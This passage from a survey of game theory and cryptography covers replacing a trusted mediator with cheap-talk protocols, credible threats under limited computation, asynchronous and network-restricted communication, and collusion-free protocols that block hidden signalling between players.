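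Draws like these are enough for oblivious transfer between players who follow the protocol. Player 1 picks two draws, one in which it heard C and one in which it heard D. It announces which two it picked, in an order that encodes a secret bit, such as D first for 0 and C first for 1. When player 1 heard D, player 2 must have heard C. When player 1 heard C, player 2 was equally likely to have heard C or D. So half the time, player 2 heard D in one of the two draws and knows that player 1 heard C in that draw, which reveals the bit. The other half of the time, player 2 heard C in both and learns nothing. Player 1 can't tell whether player 2 learned the bit. This is Rabin's form of oblivious transfer, from which players can build secure two-party protocols for any function, including ones that withstand cheating.

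The proof shows that at least one payoff outside the mixtures requires oblivious transfer, so the players need it to be able to reach all such payoffs. Hubáček and colleagues conjecture that each of them requires it, but they prove this only for protocols that leak nothing beyond the recommendations. Because of these requirements, Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (2026), look for ways to coordinate without keeping the recommendations private.

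### Without cryptography

If the players don't assume that some problems are hard to compute, they can draw only certain kinds of recommendations. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (Wang, Rane and Ishwar, 2013) identifies these kinds for protocols that must protect an honest player from a malicious one with unlimited computing power.

The possible recommendations can be drawn as a graph, with player 1's on the left, player 2's on the right, and a line between any two that can occur together. The lines divide the recommendations into connected groups. Players who can send messages simultaneously can draw a pair of recommendations securely if and only if the two are independent within each group. They first draw the group publicly, and then each player privately draws its own recommendation from that group. The public draw reveals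 nothing extra, because each player's own recommendation already shows which group it belongs to.

For the public coin in Chicken, (C, D) and (D, C) form two separate groups with one pair each, so the players can make the draw themselves. Adding (C, C) joins all three pairs into one group. The recommendations within that group aren't independent, because (D, D) never occurs, so the players can't make the mediator's draw. If the players have to take turns, they can't even toss the coin securely and can draw only independent actions.

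Requiring protection only against self-interested players, rather than malicious ones, allows more distributions. If nothing the players do affects their payoffs, for instance, player 1 can make any draw and tell player 2 the result. But Wang and colleagues point out that this weaker requirement doesn't lead to better payoffs. They rely on Aumann and Hart's *Long Cheap Talk* (2003), which shows that self-interested players who can speak simultaneously can reach exactly the convex hull of the Nash payoffs. If they take turns, they can never do better than some Nash equilibrium.

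These limits assume that the players understand each other. Blume gives an example in which a doctor and a lawyer play a version of Chicken where a player who alone chickens out gets 2 instead of 1. They simultaneously send each other one of two terms from their own profession, chosen at random, and the combination works as a coin toss that decides who should dare. Each has a 2/3 chance of understanding the other's terms, and neither knows whether the other understands. A player who understands follows the toss, and one who doesn't understand chickens out. The result is (C, C), (C, D) or (D, C), with probability 1/3 each. Each player's expected payoff is 3 2/3, compared with 3 1/2 from a public coin.

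Blume assumes that the players can't learn new words during the game. Otherwise, a player who didn't understand could look up the terms and raise its expected payoff from 3 1/3 to 3 5/6. If both players did this, they would again have only a public coin. The simple version also fails with the payoffs that Dodis and colleagues use, because a player who didn't understand would do better by daring. Blume describes more elaborate conversations, some involving misunderstandings, that produce every correlated equilibrium of Chicken.

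### Recommendations that the players can't read

Cryptography can also let players reach a broader class of equilibria than correlated equilibria. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each player decides whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it. A player who declines must choose an action without ever seeing the recommendation. The equilibrium requires only that no player wants to decline if all the others accept.

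This makes no difference in Chicken. Declining and always daring differs from obeying only when the recommendation would have been C, so a player who gains from it would also gain by disobeying a C. It can make a difference with three or more actions, because a player may want to disobey different recommendations in different ways, but a player who declines has to choose without knowing which one it would have received.

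Players would normally need a binding contract to stop them from looking at their recommendations before deciding whether to follow them. Hubáček and Park's *Cryptographically Blinded Games* (2014) uses encryption instead. The players run an MPC protocol that gives each an encrypted action, then play a "blinded" version of the game in which the moves are encrypted actions. A player can submit the encrypted action it received or replace it with another, but must decide without knowing which action was recommended.

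For every coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game, there is then a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, and the blinded game adds no other equilibrium outcomes. Both statements refer to the computational versions of these equilibria. Without cryptographic assumptions, a similar method works for four or more players with private channels. Hubáček and Park still need a very weak mediator, whose actions anyone can check and whose output doesn't affect the players' choices.

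## Are the threats behind two-player protocols credible?

Dodis and colleagues' two-player protocol relies on the threat of holding a quitter to its minmax payoff. In Chicken, the punisher does this by daring, which gives it a payoff of 5 if the quitter chickens out. But in other games, carrying out the threat can hurt the punisher.

Suppose each driver in Chicken can also ram the other. A player who rams gets −11, and a player who is rammed without ramming back gets −10. This lowers the minmax payoff from 1 to −10, so ramming becomes the protocol's punishment for quitting. But whatever the quitter does, the other player does worse by ramming than by taking either of the original actions. A quitter can therefore expect not to be rammed.

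Game theorists call this an *empty threat*. The protocol is still a computational Nash equilibrium, because that concept assumes the other player will carry out its whole plan, including the threats.

### Why the usual test doesn't fit

Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring *subgame perfection*. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point that the game could reach, including points it reaches only after a deviation. (Sequential equilibrium, which Gerardi and others use for larger groups, extends this to players who are unsure what has happened.)

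This requirement is hard to apply to players with limited computing power. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, by Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, shows why with a small game. Player 1 picks a long string $x$ and sends $f(x)$, where $f$ is a one-way function that never gives two different strings the same output. Player 2 then names a string. If that string is $x$, player 2 gets 1 and player 1 gets −1. Otherwise, the payoffs are reversed.

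Player 2 would always win with unlimited time, but with limited time it can do almost no better than guess a string at random. For any particular message from player 1, however, there is a short program that already contains the right answer, so no efficient strategy can be the best reply to every message.

Some empty threats remain possible if we require only that player 2's strategy do as well as any other program against nearly all the messages it is likely to receive. Suppose the game is changed so that both players get 2 if both send the string 0, and −2 if only one does, and both plan to pick random strings other than 0. Player 2 can't do noticeably better against the messages it expects, so the plan meets the requirement. But player 1 should send 0, because player 2 will see it and answer with 0 to get 2 rather than −2. Player 2's plan to answer 0 with something else is therefore an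 empty threat. The requirement doesn't rule it out because player 1 never sends 0 under the plan.

### Defining an empty threat

Gradwohl and colleagues instead define an empty threat directly. A player faces one if it could gain by deviating, assuming nobody makes empty threats from then on. The definition is not circular because it works backwards from the last move, after which there is nothing left to threaten. A Nash equilibrium is *threat-free* if neither player faces an empty threat at any point.

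Under this definition, players don't always have to give the best possible reply. In the first game, player 2's best reply would be to invert $f$, but failing to do so isn't a threat because it benefits player 1. In the second game, player 2's refusal to answer 0 with 0 leaves player 1 with 1 instead of 2, so the equilibrium isn't threat-free.

A version of the test for empty threats, adapted to cryptographic protocols, ignores gains of up to epsilon and considers only strategies that break the encryption with probability at most epsilon. It checks a whole round at a time, because threats that are each too small to count could add up. If play could continue in several threat-free ways, a threat counts as empty only if the deviating player gains in all of them, since that player can't choose which one will follow.

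They also give a protocol that is threat-free for many mixtures of Nash equilibria. The players pick one of the equilibria by running several encrypted coin tosses at once, and if a player quits, they play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the quitter. A player can't gain by quitting, because the protocol would have led to some Nash equilibrium, and none is worse for that player than the punishment. The other player has no reason to back out of the punishment, because it is a best reply. In the game with ramming, for example, the punishment is to dare.

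The proof requires that no other mixture of the same equilibria be strictly better for both players. It also assumes that the quitter will play its part in its own punishment. Gradwohl and colleagues acknowledge that this is disputable, since the quitter has already broken one agreement. In Chicken, for example, a player who expects the quitter to dare does better to chicken out. They reply that the players choose their final actions simultaneously, so neither can react to the other's deviation. If both expect a particular Nash equilibrium, neither gains by departing from it.

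The protocol's main limitation is that it covers only mixtures of Nash equilibria. A player's expected payoff from a mixture is an average of their payoffs in those equilibria, so it can't exceed what they get in their best one. In a game with only one Nash equilibrium, the protocol adds no new outcomes.

### A condition on every recommendation

Hubáček and colleagues worked out which other correlated equilibria two players can reach without empty threats. Write $U_i(\gamma \mid a_i)$ for what player $i$ expects when it hears the recommendation $a_i$ in the correlated equilibrium $\gamma$, and $\sigma^i$ for the Nash equilibrium that is worst for player $i$. They call $\gamma$ *Nash equilibrium punishable* if, for both players and every recommendation that the mediator might make,

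$$U_i(\gamma \mid a_i) \ge U_i(\sigma^i).$$

If two players can reach some payoffs by talking without empty threats, then some correlated equilibrium that meets this condition has the same payoffs. Conversely, if oblivious transfer is possible, the players can reach the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium that meets the condition. They use a secure protocol to draw their recommendations, and they punish a player who quits by playing the Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player.

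In Chicken, the players can match the mediator's expected payoff of 3 1/3 each by using a credible threat. Even a player told to play C expects 5/2, while its worst Nash equilibrium gives it only 1, so the threat of playing that equilibrium deters it from deviating from the protocol.

### A game that fails

A correlated equilibrium can be better than every Nash equilibrium on average and still include a recommendation that is worse. Hubáček and colleagues give a numerical example in their slides. It starts from a game with three actions for each player and adds a fourth, which we can call Out:

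| | Left | Centre | Right | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 10 | 10, 9 | −100, −100 | −25, −25 |
| **Middle** | −100, −100 | 9, 10 | 4, 9 | −25, −25 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 3 | −100, −100 | 3, 4 | −25, −25 |
| **Out** | −25, −25 | −25, −25 | −25, −25 | 9, 9 |

Without Out, the game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose among their three actions with roughly equal probability. About a third of the time they both get −100, and each player's expected payoff is about −28.

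A mediator can avoid the −100 payoffs. Following the formula in Hubáček and colleagues' paper, it draws (Top, Left), (Top, Centre) and (Middle, Centre) with probability 104/315 each, and (Middle, Right), (Bottom, Left) and (Bottom, Right) with probability 1/315 each. The expected payoff is then about 9.30 for player 1 and 9.63 for player 2.

The three rare pairs keep the players obedient. Without them, a player 1 who heard Middle would know that player 2 had heard Centre, and would switch to Top to get 10 instead of 9. With them, there is one chance in 105 that player 2 heard Right, in which case Top gives −100. Obeying and switching are then worth the same:

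$$\frac{104 \times 9 + 4}{105} = \frac{104 \times 10 - 100}{105} = \frac{940}{105} \approx 8.95.$$

Now add Out. The old Nash equilibrium disappears, because either player would rather choose Out and get −25 than expect −28. The only Nash equilibrium left is for both to choose Out, which gives them 9 each. The mediator's draw is still a correlated equilibrium, since a player who switches to Out alone gets −25, which is less than any recommendation is worth. It also still gives both players more than 9 on average. But some of its recommendations are worth less:

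| Player 1 hears | Expected payoff | Player 2 hears | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9.50 | Left | 9.93 |
| Middle | 8.95 | Centre | 9.50 |
| Bottom | 6.50 | Right | 6.50 |

Player 1 receives the recommendation Middle a third of the time. If it then quits and the players fall back on their only Nash equilibrium, it gets 9 instead of 8.95, so this fallback does not deter quitting. The minmax punishment would be harsh enough, because player 2 can hold player 1 to −25 by choosing Left, Centre and Right about equally often. But player 1's best reply is Out, which leaves player 2 with −25 as well. Player 2 would get 9 by choosing Out too, so its threat to punish is not credible.

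The −25 has to be above −28, so that the old Nash equilibrium disappears, and below the value of the worst recommendation, so that the players still obey. The rule printed in the paper would put it above 8.95, and player 1 would then switch to Out on hearing Middle. The number in the slides is low enough to prevent this.

No other correlated equilibrium of this game solves the problem. If the mediator never recommended Middle, player 2 would not follow a recommendation to play Centre, because Left would be better. Player 1 would then prefer Bottom to Top, player 2 would prefer Right to Left, and player 1 would prefer Middle to Bottom, which leaves only Out. So every correlated equilibrium except the Nash equilibrium sometimes recommends Middle. Player 1 always expects less than 9 after that recommendation, because if player 1 were certain of getting 9 from Middle, switching to Top would give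 10. Without empty threats, these players can't get more than 9 each by talking.

Hubáček and colleagues prove that there are games like this with any number of actions from four upwards.

### Revealing a recommendation

Preventing both players from quitting early would not solve the problem, because Hubáček and colleagues describe a second deviation. It works against a fair protocol and against one in which the player with the unattractive recommendations learns its own last.

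Suppose player 1 finishes the protocol and receives the recommendation Middle. Just before the players act, player 1 sends player 2 its complete record of the conversation, including the recommendation. Player 1 now has no private information left, so the players are in the same position as two players who have only talked in public. The only stable ways for them to act are Nash equilibria or mixtures of them. In this game, that means both play Out, and player 1 gets 9. Player 2 may have expected more from following its own recommendation, but it can no longer count on player 1 to play Middle.

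The same argument works in any two-player game. Every mixture of Nash equilibria gives a player at least the payoff from its worst Nash equilibrium, so a player whose recommendation is worth less than that payoff will gain by revealing everything. In Chicken, a player told to play C is not guaranteed to gain by revealing this, because the other player may then dare, leaving it with 1 instead of the 5/2 it expected.

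This deviation requires a chance to speak after the protocol has ended. Hubáček and colleagues include that chance in their definition by requiring a protocol to stay threat-free when unused rounds follow it. They argue that players often can't rule out further conversation. For example, an auction bid may not be due until long after the protocol ends. The impossibility result therefore applies to players who can always send one more message. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a realistic model that prevents this deviation would allow more correlated equilibria.

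### Other ways to model limited computing power

Subgame perfection is achievable in some games with computationally limited players. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) proposes a computational version of subgame perfection for repeated games, describes it as much stronger than Gradwohl and colleagues' concept, and shows that equilibria satisfying it can be found efficiently.

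In *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2015) analyze the strategy separately from the cryptography. They give conditions under which a game with encrypted messages represents an ideal game in which players put their choices in sealed envelopes. Two encrypted messages may be different strings, but if a player can't efficiently tell what they contain, the ideal game treats them as identical envelopes. Every sequential equilibrium of the ideal game then corresponds to a computational sequential equilibrium of the encrypted one. A designer can therefore ignore the encryption when checking whether threats are credible, but the threats must already be credible in the ideal game.

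All these models treat computation as free up to some limit. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) instead charges players for it. In the paper's opening example, you see a large odd number and must decide whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. In standard game theory, the best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is. But once the computation costs more than the extra dollar, giving up is the better choice.

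Formally, each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on the actions and on how much work the programs do. The game with the hard-to-reverse function can also be analyzed this way. Player 2 would gain 2 by finding $x$, so if the work of searching lowers its payoff by more than 2, its best reply is not to search.

Subtracting a penalty for computation from players' payoffs also changes some basic results. If randomising carries a penalty, rock-paper-scissors has no Nash equilibrium. Against an opponent who chooses at random, a player does better by always making the same choice, which avoids the penalty, but then the opponent will want to switch to whatever beats it. An equilibrium always exists if randomising carries no penalty and some other natural conditions hold.

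Halpern and Pass use this model to define a demanding way of replacing a mediator, which they call *universal implementation*. It requires that in any game where giving the mediator true inputs and following its advice is an equilibrium, running the protocol with the same inputs is also an equilibrium. This must hold whether or not the players' payoffs depend on how much they compute. The definition protects privacy even though it has no explicit privacy condition. If the protocol leaked something about one player's input, there would be some game in which another player could use the leak to compute less in a way that harms the first player, and the first player would refuse to run the protocol.

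Under mild assumptions about payoffs, universal implementation is provably equivalent to a strict form of secure computation. In this form, an attacker can achieve nothing in the protocol that it couldn't have achieved with the mediator for about the same amount of work. So if a protocol has to work for every game, assuming players are rational instead of malicious doesn't make it easier to design. Simpler protocols may be enough for narrower classes of games, such as those in which players prefer to compute less or don't want others to catch them cheating. Universal implementation only guarantees a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't rule out empty threats.

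## What changes when messages are delayed or some players cannot talk directly?

The thresholds for replacing a mediator assume that messages travel in fixed rounds and that every pair of players has a private channel. Abraham and colleagues listed both among the issues they had yet to explore. The group usually has to be larger when messages don't arrive in fixed rounds, and if some pairs lack a private channel, the result depends on who can talk to whom.

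### Silence and delay

When messages travel in rounds, everyone can see that a player who sends nothing has deviated. An *asynchronous* system has no rounds. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take arbitrarily long, so nobody can tell a silent player from one whose message is slow.

This is enough to spoil the public coin in Chicken, which the players toss by announcing two bits simultaneously. Without rounds, player 2 can wait for player 1's bit and then pick its own so that it gets to dare. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives another example, an online auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A seller who sees a new highest bid can raise the price at no cost by inserting a fake bid just below it. If all the bids arrived together, the seller would have to guess how high to set the fake one.

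*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* models delay with a *scheduler*, an imaginary opponent who decides which player moves next and which messages reach that player before the move. The scheduler must eventually deliver every message and give every player a turn, but is otherwise free. Since it is hard to put probabilities on delays, the players' strategies must work against every scheduler. The strategies form an *ex post equilibrium* if no player can gain by deviating, whatever the scheduler does.

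This is a strict requirement because the scheduler can collude with the deviators. It can't read messages, but it sees who sends them and when, so a player can signal to it by sending itself empty messages. Suppose a mediator in the game of Chicken tells whoever contacts it first to dare and the other player to chicken out. A scheduler could deliver player 2's message first unless player 1 sends itself an empty message. Player 1 can then raise its payoff from 1 to 5 by sending one, so the arrangement isn't an ex post equilibrium. More generally, if an equilibrium is robust against even one rational deviator, each player's expected payoff must be the same under every scheduler.

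Delays may still affect which actions the players take. To implement a mediator's equilibrium, cheap talk must therefore reproduce every distribution over actions that some scheduler could have caused with the mediator, and no others. A *weak implementation* may leave some of these distributions out. In some of the protocols, this avoids the exponential growth in the number of messages that a full implementation requires as the conversation with the mediator gets longer.

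### Players who never get to act

A player may wait forever for a message, or keep talking forever, and never act in the underlying game. There are two conventions for determining that player's move. Under the first, the rules of the game give each player a *default move*. Under the second, which comes from Aumann and Hart, each player leaves instructions, like a will, that can depend on everything the player has seen.

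A player can leave a will, which says what move to make for them if they never act, but this makes sense only if somebody can carry it out. A default move, which is fixed by the game, is more natural in a game like Byzantine agreement. There, a traitor who keeps a soldier from acting in time has succeeded, and the soldier shouldn't get another chance to act through a will.

The choice between wills and default moves matters because a player can threaten the others by leaving instructions in its will to punish them if a message it is waiting for never comes. With default moves, a punishment strategy doesn't seem to help unless the default moves are themselves the punishment.

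### The cost of delay

The table compares the thresholds with and without rounds. The last two columns give the smallest group that can tolerate one rational deviator plus one malicious player ($k = t = 1$).

| Implementation | Also assumed | With rounds | Without rounds | Smallest group with rounds | Smallest group without rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing further | $n > 3k+3t$ | $n > 4k+4t$ | 7 | 9 |
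| Small error | Broadcast, if there are rounds | $n > 2k+2t$ | $n > 3k+3t$ | 5 | 7 |
| Exact | Known payoffs, a $(k+t)$-punishment strategy and, without rounds, wills | $n > 2k+3t$ | $n > 3k+4t$ | 6 | 8 |
| Small error without rounds, exact with them | As above, but without rounds a $(2k+2t)$-punishment strategy | $n > 2k+3t$ | $n > 2k+3t$ | 6 | 6 |

In the first three rows, delay adds $k+t$ to the threshold. The $k+t$ deviators may never send anything, so a player has to go ahead once it has heard from all but $k+t$ players. But the missing players may be honest ones with slow connections, and all the deviators may be among the rest. The remaining players are then roughly in the position of a group that communicates in rounds and has $k+t$ fewer members but the same number of deviators. For example, when $k = t = 1$, two players may be missing and at least seven must remain, so at least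 nine players are needed.

Punishment helps because it is easier to stop deviators from falsifying the result than to stop them from blocking it. In the protocol behind the third row, deviators can't falsify the result if they make up less than a third of the group. They may still halt the conversation, but then no honest player finishes, so all the honest players' wills take effect. If the deviators are less than a quarter of the group, they can't halt it. When $n > 3k+4t$, the malicious players alone are less than a quarter, so they would need the rational players' help to cause a halt. The rational players refuse because they would be among those punished.

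If the players accept a small error, these limits rise to a half and a third, which gives the threshold in the fourth row. But the punishment must then be more powerful. With six players and $k = t = 1$, any two players must be able to punish the other four.

Even a valid punishment strategy can fail if colluders learn too much before the end. Suppose seven players, two of whom may collude, can each announce 0, announce 1 or sit out. If three or more sit out, everyone gets 1.1. Otherwise, everyone gets 1 if all the announcements are 0, 2 if they are all 1, and nothing if they differ. The mediator tosses a coin and tells everyone to announce the result. Everyone then gets 1.5 on average, so sitting out works as a punishment because it gives them only 1.1.

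But suppose the mediator first sends each player a hint. If the coin shows 0, all the hints are the same random bit. If it shows 1, the odd-numbered players get one bit and the even-numbered players get the other. A single hint reveals nothing about the coin, but players 1 and 2 can work it out by comparing theirs. If it shows 0, they would get only 1 by finishing, so they stop sending messages and collect 1.1 from the "punishment", which raises their average payoff to 1.55. The protocol prevents this by removing such hints from the mediator's messages. Players learn essentially only their own actions, and nobody can learn their own action while keeping the honest players from learning theirs.

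### Why four players aren't enough

Four players can replace a mediator exactly if they communicate in rounds and at most one of them deviates, but without rounds they need a fifth player. Geffner and Halpern (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that the $4k+4t$ threshold can't, in general, be lowered.

The main step concerns four players who want to hold a secret vote between 0 and 1, with ties going to 1. If player 4's messages are slow, the other three have to finish without it, because player 4 might be a deviator who will never send anything. Consider three elections in which this happens:

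| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Election A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Election B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Election C** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the votes are secret, player 1 can't tell A from B, so some run of B looks exactly like a run of A to player 1. In the same way, some run of C looks exactly like that run of B to player 2. Players 1 and 2 therefore send each other the same messages in all three runs.

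Now suppose everyone's true vote is 0 and player 3 cheats. It talks to player 1 as it would in C, where player 1 voted 0, and to player 2 as it would in A, where player 2 voted 0. If the coin tosses of players 1 and 2 happen to match those runs, both see what they would have seen in an election that 1 won, so both announce 1. A single false vote should never outweigh the honest 0s, so the protocol has failed. Canetti had tried a similar proof in his thesis, but Geffner and Halpern found a gap in it, which he acknowledged.

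This shows that four players can't always compute a function securely, but they might still replace a mediator. A protocol could reproduce the mediator's outcomes, then publish everybody's inputs, and still be an equilibrium if nobody could profit from the leak. Geffner and Halpern therefore built a game in which deviators can bet on the other players' inputs. The bet breaks even on average for anyone who knows only what the mediator would have revealed, so any further leak makes betting profitable. For example, if the mediator's information leaves a 1/4 chance of guessing right, a correct guess earns 3 and a wrong one loses 1.

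It is left open whether the $3k+4t$ threshold for games with a punishment strategy can be lowered. For sequential equilibrium, *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives a protocol for $n > 4k$ when no players are malicious. The protocol relies on the same paranoid beliefs as the version with rounds.

### When some channels are missing

In a large organisation, most people can't speak privately to most others, so messages must pass through intermediaries who may read, change or drop them. *Mechanism design and communication networks* (Renou and Tomala, 2012) studies when players can still report their types safely to a designer, who then chooses the outcome. The designer is a kind of mediator, so the result concerns how players can communicate with a mediator and doesn't show how to replace one.

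In their example, the designer wants to choose whichever of two outcomes, $a$ or $b$, player 2 prefers. The others believe there is a 1/3 probability that player 2 prefers $a$. Player 1 always prefers $a$, and player 3 always prefers $b$. Player 2 can message only player 1, who can message only the designer.

If these are the only links, the plan fails because player 1 controls everything the designer hears and will never send a message that leads to $b$.

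The plan works if player 3 can send messages to both player 2 and the designer. Renou and Tomala use random numbers between 0 and 1, but arithmetic modulo 3 is enough here:

1. Player 3 picks a random key, say 2, and sends it to player 2 and the designer.
2. Player 2 picks 0 if it prefers $a$, and 1 or 2 at random if it prefers $b$. Suppose it prefers $b$ and picks 1. It adds the key, which gives 3, or 0 modulo 3, and sends this to player 1.
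3. Player 1 forwards the 0.
4. The designer subtracts the key and gets −2, or 1 modulo 3, so it chooses $b$.

Player 1 learns nothing from the number it forwards. The designer will choose $a$ with probability 1/3 whatever number Player 1 sends, so Player 1 gains nothing by changing it. Player 3 can't change the odds by sending two different keys either.

This argument would fail if player 1 cared about player 2's type. Suppose player 1 always wanted the opposite of what player 2 wants. Forwarding the correct number would then always lead to the outcome player 1 likes less, so player 1 would do better to send a random number.

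Renou and Tomala solve this problem when the designer can impose an outcome that everyone considers the worst. Player 3 sends out many keys, and player 2 secretly picks one to encrypt its type. Player 2 then sends player 1 the list of keys, with the encrypted type in place of the key it picked. The designer imposes the worst outcome if its two lists differ in more than one place. With a hundred keys, a player 1 who tries to change the encrypted type has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right entry.

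The general condition for both methods is that every player has a path along which it can send messages to the designer. Any player without a direct link to the designer also needs two separate paths connecting it to the designer, but these may include links that run the wrong way, like the one from player 3 to player 2.

### Malicious intermediaries

In the network that works, player 1 has no reason to ruin player 2's message, but a malicious player 1 might do it anyway. *Secure message transmission on directed networks* (Renault, Renou and Tomala, 2014) shows when a sender can get a secret past such intermediaries with an arbitrarily small error. If one intermediary may be malicious, the sender must still have a path to the receiver when any one intermediary is removed. When any two are removed, the sender and receiver must still be connected, though the links may run in either direction.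 The network with player 3 fails this test because player 2 can't send anything to the designer without player 1.

Players who pass the test can use secure transmission to replace a missing private channel. Suppose five players, at most one of whom deviates, have two-way channels between every pair except one. The two players without a channel can reach each other through any of the other three, so they stay connected if any two of those three are removed. With four players and one missing channel, there are only two intermediaries, and removing both disconnects the pair. *Secure Message Transmission In Asynchronous Directed Networks* (Agrawal, Mehta and Srinathan, 2011) characterises the networks that allow secure transmission when messages may also be delayed.

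Two paths can be enough for simpler games. In *Robust communication on networks*, Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020) study games in which a sender has private information, a receiver acts on it, and the two have no direct link. The communication must work whatever the intermediaries' preferences, and even if a different intermediary deviates at each stage.

A majority vote would need five paths to achieve this, because with three the receiver may be unable to tell which message was sent. Suppose each path has two intermediaries and the receiver gets "green" from path 1, "blue" from path 2 and "red" from path 3. The sender may have sent "red", with the first intermediary on path 1 changing it to "green" and, a stage later, the second intermediary on path 2 changing it to "blue". The sender may equally have sent "green", with the first intermediary on path 3 changing it to "red" and, a stage later,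 the second intermediary on path 2 changing it to "blue".

Laclau, Renou and Venel's protocol needs only two separate paths between the sender and receiver. This is the minimum, because with fewer, a single intermediary could control everything the receiver hears. With two paths, the players can also reproduce every communication equilibrium, including outcomes that the sender and receiver couldn't reach by talking directly. The protocol requires players to hold meetings with groups of their neighbours, so that everyone present knows what the others heard. In the example with three paths, it takes 28 rounds and more than a hundred meetings.

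## Can talking enable collusion that a mediator would have prevented?

Preventing players from talking to each other is sometimes useful. When Maccabi, an Israeli health fund, held an auction among several insurance companies, it seated the bidders in separate rooms and had them searched for phones. An auctioneer went from room to room, reporting the results of the last round and collecting the next bids. Alwen, Katz and colleagues describe this auction in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* as a case where a server could have carried all the messages. If the bidders had run the auction by cheap talk instead, they would have needed channels to one another, which they could have used to fix their bids.

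### One private message

In the game by Abraham and colleagues where players 3 and 4 either pass or guess player 1's type, very little talk is enough to upset an equilibrium. In the full version, any of the four players can also choose PUNISH, which gives everyone a payoff of −1. If no one does, players 1 and 2 each get player 3's payoff when player 2's type is 0, and player 4's payoff when it is 1.

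If the players can talk only to a mediator who relays nothing, everyone passes and gets 1, and no coalition of three can do better.

If player 1 privately tells player 3 its type, player 3 gets 5, while players 1 and 2 each get 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3. (Abraham and colleagues say 2.5, but the payoffs they list give 3.) Player 4 still gets 1. It could punish the others, but it doesn't know about the message. Only players 1 and 3 need to collude, since player 2 doesn't have to do anything.

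In a second version, players 1 and 2 get −5 if player 3 guesses when player 2's type is 1, or if player 4 guesses when player 2's type is 0. Player 1's message is no longer worth sending by itself, because the payoff is 5 half the time and −5 the other half. But if player 2 first tells player 1 its type, player 1 can choose to write to player 3 only when a guess will help. A test for collusion that allowed only one message would miss this.

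This is why Abraham and colleagues' final definition of k-resilience lets coalition members talk for as long as they like. (The example assumes that the colluders haven't already pooled their types, although the paper's first definition of resilience lets them plan as if they had.) The final definition is reasonable if colluders will find a way to talk anyway, but it excludes every equilibrium that a mediator can support only by keeping the players apart. It assumes that the insurers can talk to each other even from separate rooms.

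### Keeping colluders apart

Lepinski, Micali and colleagues (2004) said in *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk* that earlier cheap-talk protocols for more than two players let two colluders choose everyone's payoffs without being noticed. In Bárány's scrambled list, for example, player 1 picks the permutation and player 2 picks the entry. If they agree on both choices beforehand, they decide the draw, and the other players see nothing unusual.

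Their own protocol withstands any number of colluders, but it needs sealed envelopes as well as cryptography. The players can exchange the envelopes so that nobody opens any until all have arrived. Everyone then learns their output at the same time, so a coalition can't read its recommendations first and abort if it dislikes them.

Colluders can still pool their recommendations, because this definition of security compares them with colluders who can coordinate even when there is a trusted party. The definition is too weak for poker, where two players gain an unfair advantage by telling each other their cards.

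*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) aims to prevent this too. In its ideal model, each player sits in a "Faraday cage" and can communicate only with the trusted party. Colluders may agree on a plan beforehand and compare notes afterwards, but during the game they can signal only through their moves, such as the size of a bet. A protocol is *collusion-free* if colluders can achieve no more with it than they could in the ideal model.

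### Messages hidden in random numbers

Private channels would let colluders talk unnoticed, but they can also do so when every message is public, because cryptographic messages contain random numbers. In the small ElGamal example with arithmetic modulo 23, a player encrypts C by picking a random $r$ and sending the pair $(2^r, 2 \times 8^r)$. If $r$ is 1, this is (2, 16), and if $r$ is 5, it is (9, 9). Both are valid encryptions of C. But the sender may have agreed with an accomplice that an even first number means 0 and an odd one means 1, and may pick $r$ to send one of these bits while everyone else sees an ordinary encryption.

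*Steganography* means hiding a message inside an innocent one. Lepinski and colleagues cite proofs that nobody can detect it if the innocent messages contain even a little randomness, and that secure protocols need a lot of randomness. They solve this by making hidden messages useless in one phase of the protocol and impossible in the next.

In the first phase, before anyone has cards, the players generate all the random numbers they will need and commit to them. They can hide messages in this phase, but they know nothing yet that they couldn't have told each other before the game. In the second phase, all messages are public, and the players must use the numbers they committed to. They prove this with a kind of zero-knowledge proof that has only one acceptable form, so a player can send exactly one message for any given move. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

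The envelopes protect the players' secret keys. If a player chose their own key, they could tell it to an accomplice in advance, and the accomplice could then read everything addressed to that player. Each player's key therefore depends on random strings that the others deliver in envelopes at the end of the first phase. As long as one player is honest, an accomplice can't predict the key. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one, so nobody can use an envelope to pass on what they have just read.

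Lepinski and colleagues use a card game to show that some physical aid of this kind is necessary. A dealer secretly shows player 1 three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. Suppose players 1 and 2 collude from separate cages. They can't both be right more than half the time, because if player 1 names the first card correctly, player 2 learns nothing about the second card from that guess.

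If the players replace the dealer with a protocol that uses only public messages, players 1 and 2 can agree beforehand on every random number that player 1 will use. Player 2 also hears everything player 1 hears, so player 2 can repeat all of player 1's calculations, including the one that reveals the cards, and both can be right every time.

Even with envelopes, the number of moves must be fixed in advance, because in an endless game colluders could encode their keys in their moves. Moves must also be public, because a hidden move still affects the encrypted messages, and a player could choose it to send a signal through the resulting message. The method therefore works for ordinary poker, where everyone sees which cards a player exchanges, but not for a version where the others see only how many. No protocol can prevent players from signaling by winking, coughing or pausing at agreed moments.

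### Computing with a ballot box

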